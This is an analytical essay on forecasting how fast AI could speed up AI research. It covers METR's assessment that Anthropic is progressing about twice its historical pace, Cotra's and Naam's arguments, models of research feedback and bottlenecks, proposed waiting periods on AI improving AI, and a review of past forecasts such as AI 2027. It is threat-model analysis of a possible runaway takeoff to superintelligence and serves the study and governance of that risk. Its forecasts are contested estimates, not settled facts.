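Anthropic had said in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a longer private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

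The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic had written a doubling into its policy. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company reaches its "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" threshold when two conditions hold. First, it must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the speedup must plausibly be due to AI automating that research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

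Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

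We can't tell from the data whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest earlier pace, whereas METR compared it with an average over 19 months. In the made-up example with yearly gains of 18, 12 and 29 points, progress is 1.9 times as fast as the earlier average but only 1.6 times as fast as the best earlier year. If METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers applied to Anthropic, the company would be well short of a doubling. Such data are easier to use when the threshold is a *plausible* doubling than when it is one that has already happened, and Anthropic's threshold has elements of both.

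### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that doubling the overall rate of progress is a bigger event than it sounds, because it would require AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument follows the same links as the previous section's calculations, but in the opposite direction.

Forethought assumes that training computation and better algorithms each used to account for half of AI progress, and that only algorithmic progress has sped up. For overall progress to be twice as fast, algorithms must then improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses two to three times. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to algorithmic progress, and only labour has sped up, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

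Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that researchers at Anthropic may now need an uplift of about 10, as if each of them had ten days for every calendar day. This is close to the 12 from the Slack polls but far above the spring 2026 estimates, which ranged from 1.55 to 4.

The calculation greatly magnifies any error in its starting figure. Suppose progress at Anthropic has sped up by a factor of only 1.4, METR's figure with all developers included, and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain. AI then adds 32 percent to the old pace, so algorithms improve 1.64 times as fast, and labour has to increase only 2.7-fold. That is close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, which is based on how much code Anthropic's staff produce. The same reasoning therefore supports an uplift of about 3 or about 10, depending on which of METR's estimates we start from.

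Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that nothing interferes. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of this analysis as well.

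### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about the speed of technological progress, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He argues that the data show no sign of a runaway acceleration, and that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and says that he could be wrong and that we need better data.

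Naam published this on 27 September 2026, almost six weeks before METR's assessment. METR had records that Naam could not have seen, and those records are fairly good evidence that progress at one leading lab did speed up. But his claim about the strength of the feedback is separate, and a doubled pace doesn't directly refute it.

If the loop has to be 5 to 10 times as strong to reach a strength of one, its strength now is between 0.1 and 0.2. That is about what Cunningham and colleagues' figures give if labour is a third of research effort. A loop of constant strength *s* below one eventually multiplies the pace that growing staff and chips would sustain on their own by

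1 / (1 − s).

With a strength *s* of 0.1 to 0.2, AI would make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. With *s* at 0.5, progress would become twice as fast and stay at that pace. If AI accounts for only 80 percent of a doubling, an *s* of 0.4 is enough. If it accounts for the same share of the estimated 1.4-fold speedup, *s* needs to be only 0.23, just above Naam's range.

METR's main estimate suggests a stronger loop than Naam's, but on this calculation the loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration. The calculation assumes that the loop's strength is constant and that its effects have had time to build up. If the loop is getting stronger as AI improves, its strength could already have passed one while progress was only twice as fast as before.

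### Why a doubling fits both a slow and a fast takeoff

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubled every six months until October 2025, and then doubled four times in the following year. Suppose also that AI has done all the research since October 2025, on a fixed number of chips. This isn't true of any lab, but it lets us use the earlier rule that each doubling takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the last, with β again set to 0.5.

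One possibility is that better tools or a new training method more than doubled the pace at once, but r is 0.8, so each doubling now takes 7 percent longer than the one before. Another is that the pace rose by less at first, but r is 1.5, so each doubling takes 16 percent less time than the one before. If r is exactly one, the pace doubles and then stays the same.

| r | Pace just after October 2025 | Pace in October 2026 | First four doublings | Next four | Four after that |
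|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.3 times the old pace | 1.7 times | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 2.9 times | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

All three rows have the same total progress between October 2025 and October 2026. But with r at 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the last until the equation diverges in October 2027, roughly when superintelligence would arrive under Cotra's extrapolation. With r at 0.8, eight more doublings would take until late 2029.

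The path within the year differs a little. By April 2026, efficiency would have doubled about 2.1 times if r is 0.8, and about 1.7 times if r is 1.5. If each doubling adds 4.5 points to the ECI, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the difference is about 2 points. Two versions of the same Anthropic model can differ by nearly as much, 1.6 or 1.7 points, by dprkay's reading of METR's chart.

By October 2026 the difference is larger, with a pace of 1.7 times the old one in the first case and 2.9 times in the last. METR's best estimate was about 2 times, and it said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

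## When should the observed relationships be expected to break?

The past year's progress at Anthropic fits both a slow and a fast takeoff, so a forecaster has to decide which measured relationships will continue. Some have good records. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, although developers changed their methods a great deal. The paper also compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers used much the same method throughout each family and varied mainly the amount of computation. Time horizons, mostly inferred from other benchmarks, rose with computation at similar rates in both families, over a roughly ten-thousandfold range.

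A trend that has survived many changes of method deserves more trust than one that depends on a single method. If each method stops producing gains after a year but researchers find a new one every year, the trend continues. For example, in a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard, participants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024, through 77 records.

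A trend's record is evidence only about the kinds of change it has already been through. While these trends were being measured, AI companies were adding chips and staff very quickly, and people were choosing what to research. So it is reasonable to expect the trends to hold through another new training method, but we have little evidence that they would hold through a shortage of chips. Their pace can also change, and METR's more recent estimate is that time horizons have grown faster since 2023.

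### When easy improvements run out

One relationship that people may be tempted to extrapolate is how much AI agents improve an algorithm when they work on it alone. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a short robot in an orchard. It picks the low apples faster and more cheaply than a person can, including some that people missed, but it can't reach the high ones. In slightly simplified notation, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

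k × e^(−h − a) + (1 − k) × e^(−h).

Here k is the share of improvements the agent can find, and h and a are how much humans and agents search. More agent work shrinks only the first term. If k is 0.4 and no people are searching, the first unit of agent work finds 25 percent of all the improvements, the second finds 9 percent and the third about 3 percent. The agent never finds more than 40 percent, however long it runs.

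Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that an agent in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm as much as a professional could in a week to a month. But running the agent twice did not double the gain. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together improved training by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed all of them, but most were small adjustments to settings. In the training competition, a new method that people invented cut the time by 21 percent, while two contributions from AI cut it by about 1 percent each.

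Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment from July 2026 with a similar result. Agents working on the same competition found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People cost more, at roughly $2,500 per 1 percent of speedup, but their returns fell much more slowly.

This would make progress jump when a new agent arrives and then return to its old rate. Suppose people find 5 percent of the remaining improvements each month, and a new agent quickly finds 40 percent of them. After six months, 44 percent are left, an average decline of about 13 percent a month. If no better agent arrives, the rate over the next six months will be 5 percent a month. If a better one arrives every six months and finds 40 percent of whatever is left, the average will stay at about 13 percent and the trend will look smooth. Cunningham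 and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth for this reason, and because each human discovery can open up new work for agents.

The trend holds as long as new agents keep making enough new improvements. The latest of these experiments is from July 2026, and newer agents can presumably make improvements that the tested agents could not. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, agents can sustain progress without people if each improvement lets the next agents make more than one further improvement. Whether they can depends on how many improvements are just beyond what current agents can make. Progress will be faster than the current rate if there are many, and slower if there are few.

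Progress can also stall because AI improves only one part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". If training a model takes two steps of 50 hours each, and AI keeps doubling the efficiency of the second, the total falls from 100 hours to 75, then to 62.5 and then to about 56. The first doubling makes training 33 percent faster, but the third adds only 11 percent. Extrapolating from the first doubling would predict a 2.4-fold speedup after three, but the actual speedup is 1.8-fold.

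Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, however good the AI that rewrites it. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. AI probably helps most where researchers can easily check the result, such as in making a finished model run faster. It is harder to check whether a new model design will work at full scale, so a speedup measured on making models run faster probably overstates the speedup in designing them.

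### When AI learns to do new tasks

Extrapolation can also produce forecasts that are far too low. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that past trends are often a good guide to how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do at least minimally. For tasks it can't do at all, there may be no trend to extrapolate. Benchmark scores don't rise in straight lines, so it would be a mistake to extend five years of near-zero scores linearly and conclude that a score of 100 is centuries away.

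Erdil gives examples of people who expected future AI to be a better version of the AI they already had. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well at tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules. Neural networks then learned many tasks without anyone writing rules for them. Later that decade, economists described AI as a cheap way to make predictions. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do, and it included neither programming nor mathematics.

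Erdil thinks Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise output by 0.7 percent over ten years has the same weakness. In Erdil's rough reconstruction, language models could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and automating 23 percent of those would be worth the cost, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Automation would cut the cost of these tasks by about 15 percent, raising productivity on them by 17.6 percent and overall productivity by about 0.8 percent. Erdil considers this reasonable for a cheaper and better version of 2024's language models. But every number in the calculation could change if AI learned to do other tasks.

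To forecast tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil would start from what the human brain requires. He assumes that discovering an algorithm as good as the brain's could take anywhere from perhaps 10^30 operations, the amount researchers have already used, to 10^45, a physical limit on how much evolution could have used. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would cover three of the 15, giving a 20 percent chance of discovering such an algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10 percent in case the reasoning is wrong, though he thinks other considerations raise the figure again.

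The argument against extrapolation is stronger than this alternative, whose answer depends on the upper limit. If the limit were 10^36 instead of 10^45, the chance would be 50 percent before any discount. The failed forecasts show that AI can learn tasks that were missing from the trend, but not how soon it will learn the ones missing today. The missing tasks that matter for takeoff speed include much of the "messy" work that METR excluded from its conclusion about Anthropic.

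A larger change could come when AI takes over the last research tasks that people do. Until then, those tasks limit how much AI can raise research output. Afterwards, only other inputs, such as chips, can limit output, so the uplift could be much higher than what was measured while people still did part of the work.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. Unautomated tasks hold back output, so automating many of them quickly could produce a large, possibly temporary surge. If output doubled every year for three years, an eightfold rise, and growth then returned to its old rate, a forecast from earlier data would miss the surge, and a trend fitted during the surge would be far too high for the years after it.

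### When the supply of chips slows

Algorithmic efficiency has grown quickly while AI companies have also been training much larger models. Researchers usually treat these as separate contributions, but the gain from a better algorithm may depend on how much computation a company uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At small scale, the tested innovations accounted for a gain of less than tenfold, while an earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

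Much of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this pattern to the computation that notable models used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 350 times as efficient as the LSTM. A better way of dividing computation between larger models and more data added a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gain the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

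When a new algorithm's advantage grows with computation, measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. Suppose the advantage over an old algorithm doubles each time computation rises tenfold, and companies use ten times as much computation every year. Efficiency measured against the old algorithm then doubles every year, even if researchers discover nothing. This growth stops if computation stops growing. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of modern models improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

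Cunningham and colleagues use two equations to show why this matters for takeoff. Let C be capability, A the quality of algorithms and T the computation used in training. The usual assumption is that C = A × T, so better algorithms always help. At the other extreme, C = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only while A is below T. The table holds T at 100.

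| Quality of algorithms (A) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The equations give the same results until A reaches 100, so data from before then can't show which is right. Under the second equation, AI researchers who made algorithms ten times better after that point, on fixed hardware, would not raise capability. But their improvements would take effect once more chips arrived. With A at 1,000, doubling T from 100 to 200 would raise capability fourfold, from 10,000 to 40,000.

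A milder version of this problem would still lower r, the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's work as finding that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If research effort triples every year, the first figure gives an r of 0.83 and the second gives 0.37. The figure for fixed hardware might lie in between, so an r estimated while training runs were growing is probably too high for a takeoff on fixed hardware.

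Cunningham and colleagues give a good reply to this. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were looking for such algorithms. If they expected no more chips, they would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university labs already do. The relationship between scale and efficiency would then change because researchers had changed their aims. We don't know how much this would help, because no leading lab has had to work that way for long.

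The largest models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so the 350-fold figure is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude of computation. The researchers might have found better settings for the LSTM if they had searched longer, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage. Their work covers innovations only up to 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning models.

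Whitfill and colleagues estimate how slower growth in computation would affect time horizons. In their model, only experiments limit algorithmic progress, and time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of computation, so halving the growth rate of computation would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months. They apply the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its computing power grows at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. A time horizon of one month at 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued.

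These dates start from the slower trend up to 2025, so they may already be too late. The model also assumes that more research labour, whether human or AI, can't speed up progress without more computation, which rules out a self-sustaining acceleration. It is most useful for estimating how much a chip slowdown would matter without such an acceleration. Companies may not get the chips they plan for. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

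### When people respond to the trend

Lucas warned that a relationship may fail because people change their behaviour in response to a policy. AI progress can change behaviour too. Companies that see agents getting better give them more computing power, as OpenAI has done, so research effort may come to respond more strongly to each gain in capability. Estimates of that response from before the shift would be too low.

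Rapid progress can also persuade people to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. It warns that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer.

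Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic then delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and may delay it further. The delay runs from November to January, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). According to a comment on that post, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. If AI doubles what each researcher gets done but a fifth of capabilities researchers move to safety, the labour going into capabilities is only 1.6 times its old level.

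Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company delayed by six weeks may lose its lead over a rival without much else changing, since research continues in the meantime. As a rough illustration, if the new AI model would have made research 5 percent faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back about two days.

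The delay could affect published trends more than research. Anthropic's scores on its capabilities index have recently risen by about 29 points a year. If its next model comes six weeks late, its best score could fall about 3 points below the trend before the release. Lotz reports that Anthropic has also paused model launches. Anyone who judged its progress only by released models would then underestimate the capabilities it had internally.

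Longer delays to how companies use new models may matter more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving AI. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects if these waits applied throughout a takeoff:

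| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But these results all come from one structural model, so they don't confirm one another.

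A mandatory waiting period matters more when progress is fast. If each generation of AI had to wait for the one before, a two-month waiting period would lengthen a 12-month cycle by 17 percent but double a two-month cycle. The wait would also keep the generation time from shrinking to zero, which by Ord's result would rule out infinite capability in finite time. Data from years when new models arrived slowly would therefore understate how much such a rule would slow a takeoff.

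So far these responses look too small to change the long-run trend much. A binding law or an international agreement could change it far more, and forecasts that ignored it would then be too high. Amodei still opposes stopping development altogether, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does not.

### Are structural parameters safer?

Structural models remain reliable under such changes only if their parameters stay fixed, and Coey doubts that those in the usual equation for new ideas will. AI could help researchers find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. It could also help them choose better experiments, which Coey thinks would raise λ, the response of progress to research effort. If both parameters start at 0.6, r is one. If λ rises to 0.7 and β falls to 0.5, r becomes 1.4, and a model that kept the old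 values would not predict the acceleration.

The parameters could also move the other way. Copies of one AI model may duplicate one another's work more than people do, because they have the same training and tend to produce similar ideas. That would lower λ. If λ fell to 0.3 while β fell to 0.5, r would be 0.6. Coey acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal, and the evidence for heavier duplication is also weak.

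The equation might also have the wrong form. Most takeoff models describe the state of knowledge with one number, algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty use two, because progress also depends on whether the remaining improvements are within the agents' reach. Two labs with equally efficient algorithms could get very different results from the same agents if only one lab has already used agents to find the easy improvements. When Cunningham and Shetty combine their model with the usual equation, human effort has a constant elasticity, but the elasticity of agent effort falls as agents do more. An r estimated from human research would therefore be too high for more work by the same agents.

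This is a reason to be cautious about the results of structural models, but not to abandon the models. Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace most human labour, and they give roughly even odds to widespread automation followed by such growth this century. But they warn against much confidence in that figure, partly because it relies on applying the models to conditions in which nobody has tested them. A structural model at least shows which parameter has to stay fixed, so researchers can measure it again as AI takes over more of the work.

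| Relationship | What keeps it steady now | What would change it | Today's estimate would then be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI agents working alone | Better agents arrive before the old ones run out of improvements | Few improvements lie just out of reach | Too high |
| Uplift from AI | People still do part of the work | AI takes over the last human tasks | Too low |
| Benchmark trends | The tests cover tasks AI can already do | AI learns kinds of work that the tests leave out | Too low |
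| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Training runs keep getting larger | The supply of chips slows | Too high, unless researchers find methods suited to small runs |
| Progress of released models | Companies release models soon after training them | Companies hold models back | Too low for models inside the companies |
| Returns to research (r) | People choose the problems and find most of the ideas | AI makes ideas easier to find, or its copies duplicate one another's work | Too low in the first case, too high in the second |

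Some of these changes have already begun. Anthropic is holding back models, and each time labs use a new agent, they learn how soon the easy improvements run out. OpenAI's projections show growth in its computing power slowing around 2028. Nobody has a comparable estimate of when AI will take over the last human research tasks.

If some of the changes happen at the same time, their effects may offset one another. Suppose that in 2028 slower growth in chips would by itself halve the pace of progress, while automation would double it. The trend would look unbroken, although both of the relationships behind it had changed. A forecaster who trusted the trend because it looked unbroken would be wrong as soon as companies got more chips or the gain from automation ran out.

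## How have forecasts of AI progress fared so far?

Since early 2025, forecasters have published enough dated predictions about AI that people can now check some of them against later data. Some forecasters extended a trend, some ran a structural model, and some relied on judgement.

### The seven-month doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon in March 2025. It estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. At that pace, the best models would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing METR's latest update, reports that by then they could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

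METR had also changed its tasks, so the two doubling times don't measure quite the same thing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January 2026 revision that raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. It retested 14 models, none from before 2023.

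| | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time on the old tasks | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| Doubling time on the new tasks | 196 days (old results for models before 2023) | 131 days | 89 days |

The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the horizon estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Shortening the doubling time from 196 to 131 days raises the growth rate from 1.9 to 2.8 doublings a year. About three fifths of that increase comes from the new tasks, and the rest comes from leaving out the years before 2023.

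But the new tasks explain only part of the apparent speedup. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 had already fallen to 109 days, probably because of the reinforcement learning described earlier. The change of tasks then made the speedup look larger. The seven-month doubling time fit 2019 to early 2025 well but forecast the next 20 months poorly. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original report had warned that the pace might have risen in 2024, but only six models supported the faster estimate.

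A forecaster who refits the whole record after each release will be slow to notice such a change. Poleg, who tracks METR's results, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period up to April 2026, which is barely shorter than before, but 129 days for the period since 2023.

The time-horizon scale itself could also have produced some of the speedup. Between 2023 and early 2025, the best models' horizons crossed the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that gains come most easily. But growth did not slow afterwards, as it should have if this were the main cause. The horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 100 days. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end implies a doubling time of about five months.

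If METR overestimates how long every task takes people by the same percentage, all the horizons are too long by that percentage, but the doubling time is unaffected. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling errors in these human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

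### Guessing when the trend will bend

Forecasters who expected the trend to change have not done much better. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over 2 hours.

Then forecasts started to come out too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reviews a forecast from 14 January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the recent speedup was real, and gave about an 80 percent chance that the horizon would be below 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. If a working week is 40 hours, the November result is already near the top of Cotra's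 range.

So far there is no sign of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027, though it may still come. The post estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months in early 2026, and ten months later the figure is 3.6.

A forecast can also be right about a benchmark and wrong about the work people care about. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark time horizons at 80 percent reliability with data on how AI performs in daily work at OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for its internal tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's.

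Naam's ratios probably overstate how far AI falls short. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons instead of using measured horizons. The 80 percent standard also makes the result fragile, because if a fifth of a company's tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information, AI can't reach 80 percent at any length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen tasks at AI companies at only two- or threefold.

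The same article reports a large error in the other direction. Its author had expected time horizons on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seem to be about 20 times as long. So forecasters have predicted the growth of one benchmark better than its implications for other work.

### How the AI Futures Model works

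*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains the structural model behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The model follows a leading AI company whose staff, chips and AI systems together improve its algorithms. Better algorithms and larger training runs raise effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and at *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Better AI then speeds up the next round of research. To estimate when AI will fully automate coding, the 2025 version extrapolates METR's time horizon to a length that each forecaster considers sufficient. After that, takeoff speed depends largely on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The group runs the model many times with different parameter values, some based on data and the rest on intuition.

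In April 2025, the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario based on an earlier model. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts several times. Two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, give different dates because they use different parameter values.

| Date of revision | Milestone | Before | After | Main reason |
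|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland's values) | January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the shape of the trend | December 2031 | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | Mid 2028, mid 2030 | New time-horizon data |
| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid 2028, mid 2030 | Slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue added |
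| November 2026 | AI that matches the best human researchers | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Probably in 2027 (all forecasters) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

### Why the dates moved

The December revision came mostly from changes in theory. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding. The old model had implicitly assumed that if AI doubled research output, progress would stay twice as fast forever, as though ideas never got harder to find. It also contained a bug that made the speedups too large. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and so did counting the chips needed for experiments. New parameter values added the remaining year, and only about seven months of that reflected time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted.

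The correction also changed the forecast of takeoff speed. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30 percent less time than the one before. In the new model, with Lifland's median values, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if only research taste improved, although doublings still got faster in 38 percent of the simulations.

By contrast, data drove the revision in April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, after METR changed its tasks and tested new models. If automating coding required 11 more doublings, Kokotajlo's change would bring the date about 16 months closer. Because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much, he also lowered the time horizon required from three years to one, which removes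 about 1.6 doublings, or another six months.

Nobody can say what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, and the forecasters knew this was a weak point. So in August they added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift. The simplest version of the uplift method tracks the excess over 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the level needed at 20, and the doubling time of the excess at five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

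A large error in the estimate of today's uplift has little effect on this method's forecast. If the uplift is actually 1.5, the excess is half as large, and the predicted date is one doubling time, or five months, later. The doubling time matters much more. The evidence for it comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If staff have begun to exaggerate more, coding will take longer to automate than the method predicts.

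The April revision moved the dates because one input, a reduced-form trend, had changed. The equations for how AI speeds up research stayed the same, so the revision is no evidence for or against the model's structure. A structural model's forecasts should change when the data on its inputs improve. But the dates of milestones up to full automation of coding depend heavily on the trend, so a successful forecast of full automation would mostly show that the trend had continued.

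### A test of the feedback itself

The November revision came closer to testing the structure, because it concerned how much AI was already speeding up AI research. METR assessed that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied a less than 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

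If METR is right, the model failed this test. The December correction fixed a mistake but lowered the predicted speedups, moving them further from METR's later estimate. A flawed model can do better on one test than its corrected version, so a single result is not a good basis for choosing between models.

METR may also be wrong, because its range was wide and its figure for AI's share was a guess. Suppose METR would have reported a large speedup 80 percent of the time if there was one, and 20 percent of the time if there was not. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4 percent probability of a large speedup would raise it only to about 14 percent after reading METR's assessment. To believe the speedup was probably real, they would have to doubt either the model or these assumed error rates.

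Lifland and colleagues doubted the model and looked for what had gone wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. In the median simulation of that subset, AI matches the best human researchers by February 2027. This method treats METR's figure as certain and relies on the rare simulations that fit it. The team's simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid 2027 to mid 2028.

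### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario itself made many checkable predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. The scenario predicted a best score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion.

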